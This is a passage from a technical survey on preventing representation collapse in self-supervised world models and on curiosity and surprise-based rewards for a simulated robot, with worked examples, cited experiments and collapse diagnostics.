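The encoder therefore needs its own safeguard against collapse. With a stop-gradient and the best predictor, w doesn't shrink in this example. Inverse dynamics works particularly well with curiosity, because it stops preventing collapse when the robot stands still, and curiosity keeps the robot moving. The bisimulation method of Liang and colleagues (2026) also combines an exploration bonus with a safeguard for the encoder.

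### Why seeking and avoiding the same error cancel

A designer who wants stability without inertia might try to balance the two rewards, penalizing the prediction error e with weight A and rewarding it with weight B. But the sum is

B e − A e = (B − A) e

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so only the sign of B − A matters. The agent only seeks error if B is larger, only avoids it if A is larger, and gets no reward if they are equal. Adding a task reward doesn't make the agent balance seeking error against avoiding it, because A and B still combine into a single net weight on error.

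Suppose the robot can face the wall, watch a television that shows static, or practise turning towards the door, a view it can learn to predict. The errors in this table are invented for illustration:

| Activity | Error before practice | Error after practice | Progress | Progress minus later error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Door | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
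| Door, already learned | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The robot's best option is the static if error is rewarded and the wall if error is penalized. No choice of A and B ranks the door first. Rewarding progress, meaning the fall in error, does rank the door first, even after subtracting a penalty for the remaining error. But once the robot has learned the door, the wall is the best option again.

Two different formulas can still cancel in this way. If the robot rests at position 0 and takes an action a, the squared change in position is about a² and the expected prediction error from slipping is 0.01 a². A slowness penalty with weight A and a curiosity reward with weight B add up to (0.01 B − A) a², which again favours either the largest possible action or none. A counterweight has to rank the robot's options differently from the stability reward, which a different formula doesn't guarantee.

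*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with no neural network. Its world model is a graph in which every internal state belongs to exactly one observation, so different observations can't merge into one state. The agent scores each action by its expected free energy G and chooses it with a probability proportional to exp(ζG). The sign of the scaling parameter ζ determines whether the agent favors actions with high or low G. For free exploration, Pazem and colleagues set the agent's preferences equal to its average prediction over all actions. G then measures how far the prediction for one action differs from that average.

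Suppose two of three actions leave the agent in a dark room and one takes it out. If the agent has chosen all three equally often, G is log 1.5 = 0.41 for each action that stays and log 3 = 1.10 for the one that leaves. The probability that the agent leaves is 6% with ζ = −3 and 80% with ζ = +3. Negative values of ζ are conventional in this literature, and Pazem and colleagues acknowledge that such values produce the dark room problem here. They make ζ positive while the agent learns its world model, and give the agent a goal only afterwards.

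They call this G an information gain, but it doesn't shrink as the agent learns. In the example, leaving still scores 1.10 however well the agent knows the exit, as long as the agent keeps choosing the three actions equally often. Leaving would also score 1.10 if the exit led at random to one of ten new rooms, so the agent has no special attraction to randomness.

### Which features the agent should predict

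The best-known experiments on curiosity and representations date from 2017 to 2022. They asked which representation to use for measuring the error.

Curiosity objectives that reward prediction error work poorly when the error is measured in pixels. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal et al., 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent will never predict their pixels, so it would watch them forever. The paper instead measures prediction error in features trained with inverse dynamics, an objective that does not reward the encoder for representing the leaves.

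Pathak and colleagues ran their main test on a nine-room map in the game Doom, where the agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. From a start about 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity never found the vest, while an agent with curiosity about inverse-dynamics features reached a perfect score. From 350 steps away, the agent using inverse-dynamics features reached a perfect score in two-thirds of runs, and an agent with curiosity about pixels never succeeded. The researchers then replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the 270-step task. Curiosity about inverse-dynamics features still gave a perfect score, but curiosity about pixels, which had worked without the noise, did much worse. As a control, they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the goal.

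The same work also shows that a policy can degrade when little curiosity reward is left. An agent trained only on curiosity in the first level of Super Mario Bros. covered an average distance of 319 in the third level without further training. After more training in the third level, again on curiosity alone, the average fell to 98. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent couldn't get past a hard point in the level and already knew everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly degenerated.

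*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared four kinds of features across 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents did not receive the score. They also received no signal that a game had ended, because in many games a reward for staying alive is enough to produce a high score.

| Features | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Poor in all environments compared |
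| Fixed random network | Higher score than random play in 70% of Atari games |
| Inverse dynamics | Higher score than random play in 75%, and than the random network in 55% |
| Variational autoencoder | Same as or worse than the random network and inverse dynamics, and somewhat unstable |

The random network did well for an untrained encoder. Its weights are fixed, so it can't collapse during training and it gives the predictor a fixed target, but it may still lose information that matters. When agents moved from the first level of Super Mario Bros. to one with a different colour scheme, curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features transferred but curiosity based on random features didn't.

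Beating random play is a weak test, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random. Burda and colleagues also suspect that games suit curiosity because designers arrange them to reward players for reaching something new. In Breakout, for instance, hitting more bricks makes the pattern of bricks more complicated, and losing returns the agent to a starting screen it can already predict. The robot's room was not designed to reward novelty in this way.

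Two details of their method affect collapse. They normalized the features within each batch to keep the reward on a consistent scale, which also mildly constrains the features' spread. They also divided the reward by a running estimate of the spread of its discounted sums. Without the feature normalization, this division would hide a shrinking encoder. If w halved, the raw error would fall to a quarter of its previous value, but the divided reward would return to its old size once the running estimate adjusted.

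### The noisy television

A curious agent can keep returning to a source of randomness indefinitely because it never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it in a 3D maze with nine rooms and a reward only at the goal. Agents with no curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower with both inverse-dynamics and random features, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after much longer training.

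Inverse-dynamics features withstood the white noise in Doom, where the noise was unrelated to the agent's actions. But when a television changes because the agent presses a button, the new picture helps to reveal that action. Encoding the screen therefore helps to infer the action, even though the next picture remains unpredictable. This explanation fits both results, though neither experiment tested it.

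The robot's slipping wheels are a similar source of noise. They add a prediction error of 0.01 a² that training cannot remove, so a robot rewarded for prediction error would keep making the largest movements it could.

### One loss for the representation and the reward

Pathak and colleagues trained the encoder with inverse dynamics and used a separate prediction error as the reward. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) uses a single loss for both. The encoder and a recurrent predictor learn to predict representations several steps ahead, and the policy receives the prediction error as its reward. The targets come from a slowly averaged copy of the encoder, with a stop-gradient applied to them.

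The loss compares vectors after scaling them to length 1, so shrinking the representation doesn't lower the loss. Mapping every image to the same direction would still bring it to zero. Only the update rule discourages this collapse, and the theorems for linear encoders don't cover a case where the policy also changes the data to increase the loss.

Guo and colleagues give an intuition for why the features stay meaningful. The target network starts out random, so the encoder first learns whatever helps to predict random features of the future. The target network, a slow copy of the encoder, then absorbs this information, so its targets become more informative and the encoder has more to learn. When they froze the target network at its random start, performance fell sharply in both of their test suites. A frozen target can't collapse during training, so the learned targets evidently contributed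 something beyond avoiding collapse.

The method was tested on eight 3D tasks that require long sequences of actions. In one, the agent has to pick up a bat, knock a ball down, place it on a sensor and enter a chamber to reach an apple. With curiosity added to the task reward, a single agent performed strongly on five of the eight tasks and surpassed humans on four. Inverse-dynamics curiosity and random network distillation (RND), which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, each failed to get a positive score on most of the tasks. With curiosity as the only reward, the method earned some task reward on only two.

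BYOL-Explore also coped with a version of the noisy-television problem. Guo and colleagues filled half of the screen in the game Montezuma's Revenge with random blocks that changed whenever the agent chose to do nothing. The RND agent kept choosing to do nothing and its score stayed flat, while BYOL-Explore, with a larger predictor than usual, played about as well as without the noise. They hypothesize that the encoder discarded the blocks because they were unpredictable and didn't help to predict anything else.

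The same pressure could make the encoder discard information about the kicked ball, and the curiosity reward would then not depend on the ball. Guo and colleagues also concede that their method isn't designed to fully handle random environments, and say their successes came from tasks with fairly deterministic dynamics.

### Rewarding what the agent learns

A reward for learning avoids the television without relying on the encoder to discard it. One such reward is information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's estimate of how the world works. Suppose the brightness of the static varies around an unknown mean with a variance of 1, and the robot's initial uncertainty about the mean also has a variance of 1. The expected reward for the n-th observation is then

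| Observation | Squared prediction error | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.00 | 0.347 |
| 10th | 1.10 | 0.048 |
| 100th | 1.01 | 0.005 |

The prediction error never falls below 1, because the static stays random. The information gain falls towards zero, because after 100 observations the robot's estimate of the mean is already quite accurate and one more observation changes it little.

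Computing this for a neural network is expensive, so practical methods approximate it. In the 270-step Doom task, Pathak and colleagues report an average score of 46% for an agent using one approximation, VIME, and 100% for their own agent. The two agents used different learning algorithms. Without curiosity, the VIME agent's algorithm scored 26% and the other scored 0%. Both forms of curiosity therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't show that prediction error is the better signal in general.

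#### Slow features and learning progress on a simulated humanoid

Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. *Intrinsically Motivated Acquisition of Modular Slow Features for Humanoids* (Kompella and Wiskott, 2017) measured learning progress directly in a much smaller setting and combined it with slow feature analysis. A simulated iCub humanoid robot stood at a table with three moving objects and could turn its head to three positions. After every 40 images, it chose whether to keep its current view or switch to a randomly selected other one.

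An incremental version of slow feature analysis learned from the images. The reward had two parts:

- A progress reward paid for a fall in the size of the encoder's weight changes since the previous set of images.
- An "expert" reward paid for weight changes that were already close to zero, so that the robot stayed with a view until it had finished learning it.

Once the features had settled, the system froze them, filtered out views that they already described and began a new set of features.

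One object jumped between two positions along one coordinate at a fixed rate, while its other coordinate changed at random. A second object moved entirely at random, and a third drifted slowly along one coordinate and faster along the other. In all 10 trials, the robot first learned the jumping object, then the drifting one, and never settled on the random one. The learned features followed the regular coordinate of the jumping object and the slow coordinate of the drifting one.

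In a separate test, the system chose among three artificial signals, one of which was always zero, the equivalent of a dark room. It consistently settled on the easier of the two signals that contained something to learn. Kompella and Wiskott then replaced the zeros with an even easier signal partway through training. The system switched to the new signal if the change came while it was still exploring a lot, but kept its earlier choice if the change came late. A stronger expert reward made it settle on a signal earlier.

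Slowness and curiosity don't cancel here because slowness trains the encoder, with a constraint that fixes the variance of its outputs, while curiosity determines which data it trains on. The robot's head movements didn't affect the objects, so the experiment tested where the robot looked, not whether it could act on the world. Kompella and Wiskott cite earlier work in which a humanoid robot using a previous version of the method learned to topple, grasp, and pick up and place a cup.

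The variance constraint also matters for the reward, because without it a collapsing encoder can lower the prediction error even when the predictor has learned nothing. For example, if the encoder halves w, an error of 0.4 falls to 0.1, and a reward equal to the drop in error is 0.3.

### Choosing between seeking and avoiding surprise

An agent can also seek surprise at some times and avoid it at others. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) describes two earlier methods that alternate over fixed periods. One, from 2021, sets a surprise-seeking player against a surprise-avoiding one, which can make training unstable. The other, from 2022, trains a single agent with two sets of skills.

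Their own method lets a bandit algorithm choose, meaning one that repeatedly picks from a few options and learns which pays best. The reward in each episode is either log p(s), as in *SMiRL*, or −log p(s). To judge the choice, the bandit compares the entropy H of the states visited in the episode with the average entropy H_rand for an agent that acts at random:

feedback = |H − H_rand| / H_rand

For example, if entropy is 10 under random behaviour, 4 when avoiding surprise and 12 when seeking it, the feedback is 0.6 for avoiding surprise and 0.2 for seeking it. The bandit then mostly chooses to avoid surprise. The idea is that a large difference in entropy from random behaviour, in either direction, shows control over the environment.

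The policy receives the bandit's current choice as an input. Without it, the policy couldn't tell the two kinds of episode apart, and if they were equally common, their rewards would again cancel to an average of zero for any state.

Each fixed objective clearly failed in at least one experiment. In a static maze, the agent that avoided surprise stood still, while the one that sought it found the goal. In a game about catching randomly moving butterflies, the agent that avoided surprise caught them, since a caught butterfly no longer moves, while the one that sought surprise left them alone. The adaptive agent chose to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris and on the large butterfly map, where it caught more than half of the butterflies without any task reward.

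On the small butterfly map, both objectives changed the entropy by about the same amount, and the bandit settled on seeking surprise. That was the wrong choice for the task, although even random behaviour catches most of the butterflies on a map that size. This result is hard to reconcile with Hugessen and colleagues' claim that the agent matched or beat one trained on the task reward in all of these purpose-built environments.

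Results on five simplified Atari games were mixed. In Freeway and Breakout, the adaptive agent came close to the agent trained on the game score. In Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, the score was only weakly related to entropy, and an agent trained on the score produced about as much entropy as random play. In the full version of Freeway, with images as input, the agent that avoided surprise scored zero, and the adaptive agent scored slightly more than the one that sought surprise.

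The feedback measures how much control the agent has over entropy but not whether that control is useful. A television with a remote control would probably also attract this agent, because constantly pressing the button would raise the entropy far above its level under random behaviour.

### Uncertainty about what the robot can't see

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines a stability reward that doesn't favour hiding. The agent's world model has memory and maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, including things out of view. The reward depends on this belief, not on the current image. A robot facing a wall sees nothing surprising, but its belief is still uncertain if it doesn't know where a ball is.

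Let q be the current belief and q̄ the average of all beliefs so far in the episode. Rhinehart and colleagues compare several rewards, three of which are closely related:

- The certainty reward is the negative entropy of q, so it penalizes not knowing.
- The information-capture reward is −KL(q‖q̄), where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far q differs from q̄, so it penalizes a belief that changes.
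- The niche-creation reward is the expected value of log q̄ under q, and equals the sum of the other two.

Suppose the ball can be in ten equally likely places, and the episode is long enough for its first few steps not to matter. The rewards per step are then:

| Behaviour | Certainty | Information capture | Niche creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces the wall, doesn't know where the ball is | −2.30 | 0 | −2.30 |
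| Watches the ball move around | 0 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Has stopped the ball | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only niche creation gives stopping the ball a higher reward than both alternatives. Information capture, the paper's main method, gives the maximum reward to a permanently ignorant robot, because the robot's belief never changes.

The experiments nevertheless favour information capture. In TwoRoom, the agent can hide in an empty room or tag moving particles in another room to stop them. In a 3D room it can trap or freeze a bouncing box, and in Doom it can shoot approaching monsters. The comparison includes *SMiRL* applied to the images, a reward for how much each image narrows the agent's belief (information gain), and an expert with access to hidden information or the game's own reward.

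| Reward | TwoRoom, particles stopped | Large TwoRoom, particles stopped | 3D room, time box captured | Doom, monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information capture | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| *SMiRL* on images | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
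| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Expert | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

*SMiRL* on images did worse than random actions in all four environments, and its agent often hid from the moving objects. The agent rewarded for information gain mostly watched the objects without stopping them. Adding information gain to niche creation worked well in three environments, but in Doom the agent kept the monsters in view without killing any. Rhinehart and colleagues credit the success of information capture to the exploration it encourages by not penalizing an uncertain belief. The agents evidently didn't stay uncertain permanently, but these results aren't evidence that a penalty on uncertainty prevented it.

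The system handles curiosity with a second policy, which it rewards for visiting states where several versions of the dynamics model disagree. This disagreement approximates information gain about the model. The data this policy collects trains the world model but not the policy that seeks stability. Because each policy has its own reward, the two objectives don't cancel. Exploration matters because an agent whose world model has no data on the ball has no uncertainty about it, and so no reason to look for it.

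The world model still needs protection against collapse. If the belief were the same for every history, −KL(q‖q̄) would always be zero, its maximum, and the agent would have no reason to act. Rhinehart and colleagues train the model to reconstruct images and don't update it with the policies' objectives, so it isn't directly trained to increase the reward by making the belief less informative.

They acknowledge another problem with their reward. People and animals are sources of uncertainty, so an agent with this kind of objective may learn to trap or destroy them. In the robot's room, preventing the ball from moving could mean stopping the person who kicks it.

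## Testing for collapse and comparing counterweights

Trivial solutions score perfectly on the loss and the stability reward, so a test for collapse has to use a measure on which they score badly. The tests below start with those that take the least work to run, which also miss the most cases of collapse.

Testing the encoder requires a fixed set of recordings made while the robot follows a varied policy, such as driving randomly around the room, not while it is parked.

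### Variance per dimension

The quickest test is to compute the variance of each of the representation's 64 numbers across the recordings. If every variance is close to zero compared with its value before training, the encoder has collapsed completely.

Healthy variances rule out constant features but little else. Sixty-four copies of one feature, a representation of the background alone, and the clock-like state that ignores the camera all pass the test. Computing the variance within each episode exposes a representation of the background, which doesn't change during an episode, but not one that tracks a fan or a wall clock. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang and colleagues note that their analysis can't separate such predictably moving distractors from the background.

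The result also depends on where in the network the designer measures. Many models pass the encoder's output through a small extra network, the projector, and apply the spread constraint only to the projector's output. The projector often uses batch normalization, which subtracts each number's average over the batch. Suppose each number in the encoder's output has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 across images. Variation between images then accounts for only about 1% of its mean square, but this doesn't affect the loss because the projector removes the mean.

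In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this share in LeWM, the world model that uses SIGReg. After one epoch (a single pass over the data), it was 3–4% at the encoder and about 35% after the projector. They trained ten models on four tasks at once and counted a run as collapsed if the encoder's share ended below 5%. Five of the ten runs collapsed with SIGReg, and all ten did without it. When they switched to a different implementation of the same attention calculation, no SIGReg run collapsed, though all ten were still degraded. Adding a term that acts directly on the encoder prevented both collapse and degradation, and raised planning success from about 32% to 65%. These runs lasted only two epochs, while other groups trained LeWM for ten, so the collapse rate may not apply to longer runs.

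### Effective rank

Effective rank detects copies that the variance test misses. The designer finds the principal directions of the representation and divides the variance along each one by the total, which gives shares p_i. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

If two directions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the effective rank is 1.38. Two equal shares give 2, and 64 equal shares give 64.

The formula for effective rank uses only shares, so shrinking the representation by a factor of 1,000 leaves the result unchanged. In an extreme case, the test measures rounding errors. Sun and colleagues' fully collapsed models had an effective rank of 69, compared with 53 for their healthy ones, so the variance test has to come first. Effective rank also subtracts the mean, so it misses a large component that all images share. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* pairs it with the average cosine similarity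 between representations, which approaches 1 when they all point the same way.

Some papers use a different formula under a similar name. *RankMe* (2022) proposed a rank measure to predict, without labels, how well a representation would serve later tasks. It uses shares of the singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the variances. In the example with two directions, it gives 1.75 instead of 1.38. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) found a much larger gap in a middle layer of an undamaged language model with 1,024 dimensions. Effective rank was 1.06, because one direction carried 99.5% of the variance, while RankMe was 120.

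A higher rank isn't always better. When Wang trained the language model repeatedly on the same eight examples, its effective rank nearly doubled, from 175 to 329, but its loss on new text ended 75% higher than a normally trained model's. The robot's encoder might behave differently, but anyone checking only for a fall in rank would have rated the worst language model best. Low rank can also be correct, as in the dot world of Ivashkov and colleagues, where two directions were enough.

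A score for how closely the distribution matches a Gaussian can't replace a measure of how variance is spread across directions. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) added SIGReg directly to LeJEPA's encoder output. Several measures of Gaussian shape improved substantially, but the variance stayed concentrated in a few directions.

### A separate probe for each factor

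Variance and rank don't measure content, so the next test is to fit a probe for each factor that matters. One convenient score is the probe's squared error divided by the factor's variance. A score of 0 means perfect recovery, and 1 means the probe does no better than always guessing the factor's mean. Averaging over factors can hide a total failure, because a representation that encodes a game's points perfectly but nothing about the ball gets a middling average.

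A trained encoder's probe error should be compared with that of an untrained encoder with random weights, not with 1, because random networks preserve much of their input. In Karmann and colleagues' version of Pong, a probe on a random encoder had an error of only 0.143 for the ball. A trained encoder with an error of 0.163 would look good compared with 1, even though training had made the ball slightly harder to recover.

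Other controls test the probe. *ε-WM* (2026) used probes to find which joint of a simulated robot had failed. Their accuracy was 0.89 on one of the model's internal states and 0.19 with shuffled labels, close to the chance level of 0.2, so memorization by the probe doesn't explain the result. Factors must also vary independently in the test data. If the bat always follows the ball, a probe can infer the bat's position from the ball alone.

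A linear probe tests whether information is easy to extract, while a larger network tests whether it is present at all. In one of Karmann and colleagues' games, the error for the obstacle was 0.416 with a linear probe and 0.011 with a six-layer network, using the same representation. If the system plans ahead, the probe should also be run on predicted representations. Karmann and colleagues' best model encoded the ball in Pong with an error of 0.005, but the error rose to 0.122 after five predicted steps.

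A good probe result doesn't guarantee good planning, and Boylan and Hokamp call probes "diagnostic, not decisive". They compared two models on the block-pushing task Push-T. A linear probe explained 66% of the variance in the block's orientation for a model trained to pick out the true next representation from a batch, and 51% for their action-matching model. But planning succeeded in 62.5% of trials with the first model and 86.7% with the action-matching model.

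### Swapping inputs and actions

A probe can succeed even when a recurrent state has stopped responding to the camera, because the first image of an episode may have shown a fact that never changed. To test for this, the designer runs the model twice from the same start and switches one run to images from another recording. If the two states stay identical, the camera images are not affecting the state. If they differ by far less than the states of two unrelated recordings do, the state may be a running average over such a long period that new images barely change it.

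An encoder that encodes only camera flicker still responds to every new image, so a response to the swap doesn't show that the state encodes anything useful. Changing one factor at a time, such as moving only the ball, is more informative. In a related test, *ε-WM* switched off parts of a trained model's internal state and measured how much the prediction error grew.

To test the predictor, Boylan and Hokamp replaced the action in a recorded clip with one from another clip and divided the new prediction error by the original one. On Push-T, the ratio was 152 for the SIGReg model and 9.6 for the action-matching model. They warn against comparing these ratios between models, since a tiny original error inflates the ratio. Both models had a higher error on the altered clip at least 99.95% of the time.

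They also replaced the true next representations with ones from another clip. A representation of the background alone can pass this version of the test, because another clip usually has a different background. In the three-signal example, with background b, position p and noise n, swapping the future raises the error for z = b from 0 to 2. Swapping the action leaves that error at 0 but raises the error for z = p to 0.38. Taking the replacement future from elsewhere in the same episode would stop a background-only representation from passing.

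*Dueling World Models* (2026) measures how far apart the predictions for different actions are in the same state. In a grid world where moving distractors filled part of the view, this distance shrank to almost zero. However, predictions can be far apart and still wrong. Qiao and colleagues therefore compared the distances between predicted outcomes with those between the real outcomes in the simulator. On the two-room navigation task TwoRoom, the rank correlation was only 0.35 for LeWM and 0.53 for their own model. This test is strict, but it requires a simulator or a robot that can try several actions from the same state.

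### Comparing the policy with one that does nothing

To test whether behaviour has collapsed, the designer can compare the trained policy with one that always chooses the null action. The designer runs both from the same starting states, with the same disturbances, and compares their total stability reward and how often they choose each action. The reward should be computed from the true state or from a fixed encoder that has passed the other tests, because a collapsed encoder gives every policy a perfect score.

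The robot starts on its track at p = 1. If its displacement decays by itself, an agent that does nothing has a cost near zero, so the reward barely distinguishes it from a skilled agent. In the unstable version, where displacement grows by 10% per step, doing nothing gives a cost of about 3.1 over 22 steps, so an agent with a cost near zero must be controlling the robot's position.

Counting actions can identify an agent that mostly chooses the null action, but not one that is busy without achieving anything, like Metoyer's agents that kept dropping and picking up a key. The designer should therefore also count changes in the world, such as doors opened or places visited. The designer also needs to compare results with random behaviour. Boylan and Hokamp report that random actions solve 48% of trials on the cube-moving task under their protocol, so success rates of 60–80% there are less impressive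 than they look.

An agent may also be still because it has succeeded, for example by trapping a bouncing ball. The comparison should therefore cover whole episodes and not only their final steps.

### Three games and one architecture

*MotionJEPA*, which Karmann and colleagues published in September 2026, is probably the most direct comparison of counterweights for the encoder. They built three simple games whose factors are easy to separate:

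- In Pong, the agent controls both bats. The other factors are the ball and a slowly changing score.
- In Dino, a dinosaur jumps over cacti. Clouds, the sky colour and the remaining lives are also visible.
- In Golf, the agent moves a ball past sliding bars and a rotating cross, over a wood texture.

All models used the same image encoder, predictor and training schedule, and trained on 10 million four-frame episodes. The representation had 192 numbers, while the games have only six to eight factors apart from velocities, so lack of space can't explain a missing factor. The table gives probe errors for Pong with default settings, averaged over three runs.

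| Counterweight | Ball | Bats | Score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.260 | 1.001 | 0.930 | 1.058 |
| Untrained random encoder | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.116 |
| SIGReg across episodes (LeWM) | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 | 0.658 |
| SIGReg across episodes, stop-gradient | 0.174 | 0.331 | 0.007 | 0.171 |
| SIGReg over batch and time together | 0.890 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.284 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.657 |
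| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

SIGReg and inverse dynamics have almost the same average error, but SIGReg keeps the slowly changing score, while inverse dynamics keeps the bats that the agent moves. Both lose the ball. According to a caption in the paper, SIGReg keeps the bats, but that is true only of the tuned version, where the error is 0.018. The random encoder has a lower average error than either, so training removed information that was available at the start.

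Probes fitted during training show when this happened. In Dino, LeWM's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps but was back at 1.0 by step 20,000, and the training loss did not reflect this increase.

#### The difference-image remedy

MotionJEPA subtracts each image from the next, which removes everything that stayed the same. A second encoder turns this difference image into a vector d, and a network D has to predict d from the representations before and after the change:

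loss = self-prediction loss + 0.25 SIGReg(z) + 2 SIGReg(d) + 0.5 × mean of (D(z(t), z(t+1)) − d(t))²

SIGReg keeps d from collapsing. The rest of the method works much like inverse dynamics, except that the target comes from the images. The method can therefore prevent collapse without a record of the actions, and it can also preserve things the agent doesn't control.

In the three-signal example, subtraction removes the background and leaves the changes in position and noise. If d contains the change in position, scaled to variance 1, then z = b gives an error of 1 and z = p gives 0. An encoder that keeps the noise could also predict a d made of noise, but this increases its self-prediction loss. All three games are deterministic, so they don't test how well the method works when much of the change between images is noise.

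With the same weights in every game, MotionJEPA had an average error of 0.004 in Pong, 0.021 in Dino and 0.061 in Golf. No other method got the error for every factor below 0.1 in all three games.

#### How tuning changed the ranking

Karmann and colleagues then tuned each competing method separately for each game, trying weights from 0.1 to 100. The table shows the average error before and after tuning.

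| Counterweight | Pong | Dino | Golf |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg across episodes | 0.658 → 0.061 | 0.394 → 0.282 | 0.763 → 0.760 |
| SIGReg across episodes, stop-gradient | 0.171 → 0.048 | 0.645 → 0.332 | 0.811 → 0.745 |
| SIGReg over time only | 1.077 → 0.687 | 0.913 → 0.697 | 1.053 → 0.985 |
| SIGReg over batch and time together | 0.284 → 0.008 | 0.331 → 0.301 | 0.694 → 0.299 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.657 → 0.651 | 0.649 → 0.606 | 0.727 → 0.727 |
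| MotionJEPA (not tuned per game) | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.061 |

In Pong, tuning nearly closed the gap. SIGReg over batch and time together reached an error of 0.008, and ordinary SIGReg, which had been useless for the ball, reached 0.163. But the same variants stayed near 0.3 or higher in Dino and Golf, so the Pong result alone doesn't show that tuning removes the bias towards slow features. Tuning couldn't help inverse dynamics much in any game, because no weight makes the score or the sliding bars informative about the agent's actions.

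After tuning, SIGReg applied only over time did the opposite, encoding the ball in Pong (0.022) and the cactus in Dino (0.005) but losing the score and the sky, which hardly change within an episode.

The best weights found for ordinary SIGReg, 100 in Pong and 0.1 in Golf, were at the two ends of the search range, so weights outside it might have done better.

#### Planning against a fixed background

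To test planning, Karmann and colleagues replaced the plain backgrounds of four standard control tasks with a wood texture. Each episode used a different piece of the texture, which stayed fixed throughout. The task columns give success rates for goals 25 steps away.

| Method | Cube | Push-T | Reacher | TwoRoom | Mean, 25 steps | Mean, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg (LeWM) | 43.6% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 28.8% | 20.4% | 11.8% |
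| SIGReg over batch and time | 55.2% | 14.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% | 41.7% | 31.9% |
| Inverse dynamics | 76.0% | 83.6% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 77.2% | 59.3% |
| MotionJEPA | 78.0% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 99.6% | 81.8% | 70.3% |
| MotionJEPA + inverse dynamics | 80.8% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 100.0% | 86.4% | 71.6% |

Several groups measured success rates of 84–96% for LeWM on Push-T with plain backgrounds. A wood texture irrelevant to the task reduced this to 4%. Inverse dynamics did far better on these tasks than its probe results in the games would suggest, because the tasks mostly depend on things the agent controls. MotionJEPA's advantage over inverse dynamics comes mainly from Reacher, the arm-positioning task, and part of that could be due to tuning. Inverse dynamics had a weight of 1 on every task, while Ivashkov and colleagues had used 5 on Reacher. LeWM also kept its default weight, although tuning had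 helped it greatly in Pong.

### Independent comparisons

Karmann and colleagues designed both the games and the winning method. One of them, Randall Balestriero, also co-wrote the papers that introduced LeWM and the inverse-dynamics model. His involvement makes badly configured baselines less likely, but it doesn't make the test independent. No other group appears to have tested MotionJEPA yet.

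Other work does support the ranking of the older methods on tasks where little moves. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) trained LeWM on a task called SLIM. Plain LeWM succeeded in at most 2 of 400 trials per run. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised success to 32–37%. In a control with shuffled actions, success was close to zero, so the benefit depended on the actions and not just on having another loss. Changing the predictor and adding an image-patch decoder didn't help without inverse dynamics. In those models, the probe missed the pusher's position by 166 pixels, compared with 5 to 9 pixels in every version with inverse dynamics. On a version of Push-T, inverse dynamics raised success from about 53% to 83%.

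Among spread constraints, the exact target seems to matter less. Sun and colleagues combined their encoder term with eight constraints, four that aim for a Gaussian and four that don't. LeWM's planning success ranged from 63% to 75%, and a target shaped like a sphere did best. Without the encoder term, the models in their matched comparison reached only 24–48%. Ease of tuning may be a better basis for choosing a constraint. Terver and colleagues found that VICReg and SIGReg reached similar peak accuracy on small photographs, but VICReg needed more careful tuning. In *Drive vs. Decay*, both runs with VICReg became unstable, while SIGReg raised the effective rank from 107 to 186.

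Results also depend heavily on the evaluation. Boylan and Hokamp's SIGReg models solved 85.5% of TwoRoom trials with goals 25 steps away and 17.0% with goals 100 steps away. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) independently reimplemented LeWM from the released code and paper to try to reproduce its results on this task, but three of the four training runs appeared not to converge. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method unless the protocols match.

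### Choosing and weighting the counterweights

To choose a counterweight, the designer first lists the factors that the representation must preserve. For a robot that has to cross several rooms without hitting a ball, these might be the robot's position, the ball's position and the room the robot is in. The designer then notes whether each factor changes within an episode, whether the agent's actions affect it, and whether a reward or label depends on it.

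The next step is to find a term whose loss rises when the encoder drops that factor. We can test each term with the substitution check before any training. The table summarizes the options.

| Counterweight | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
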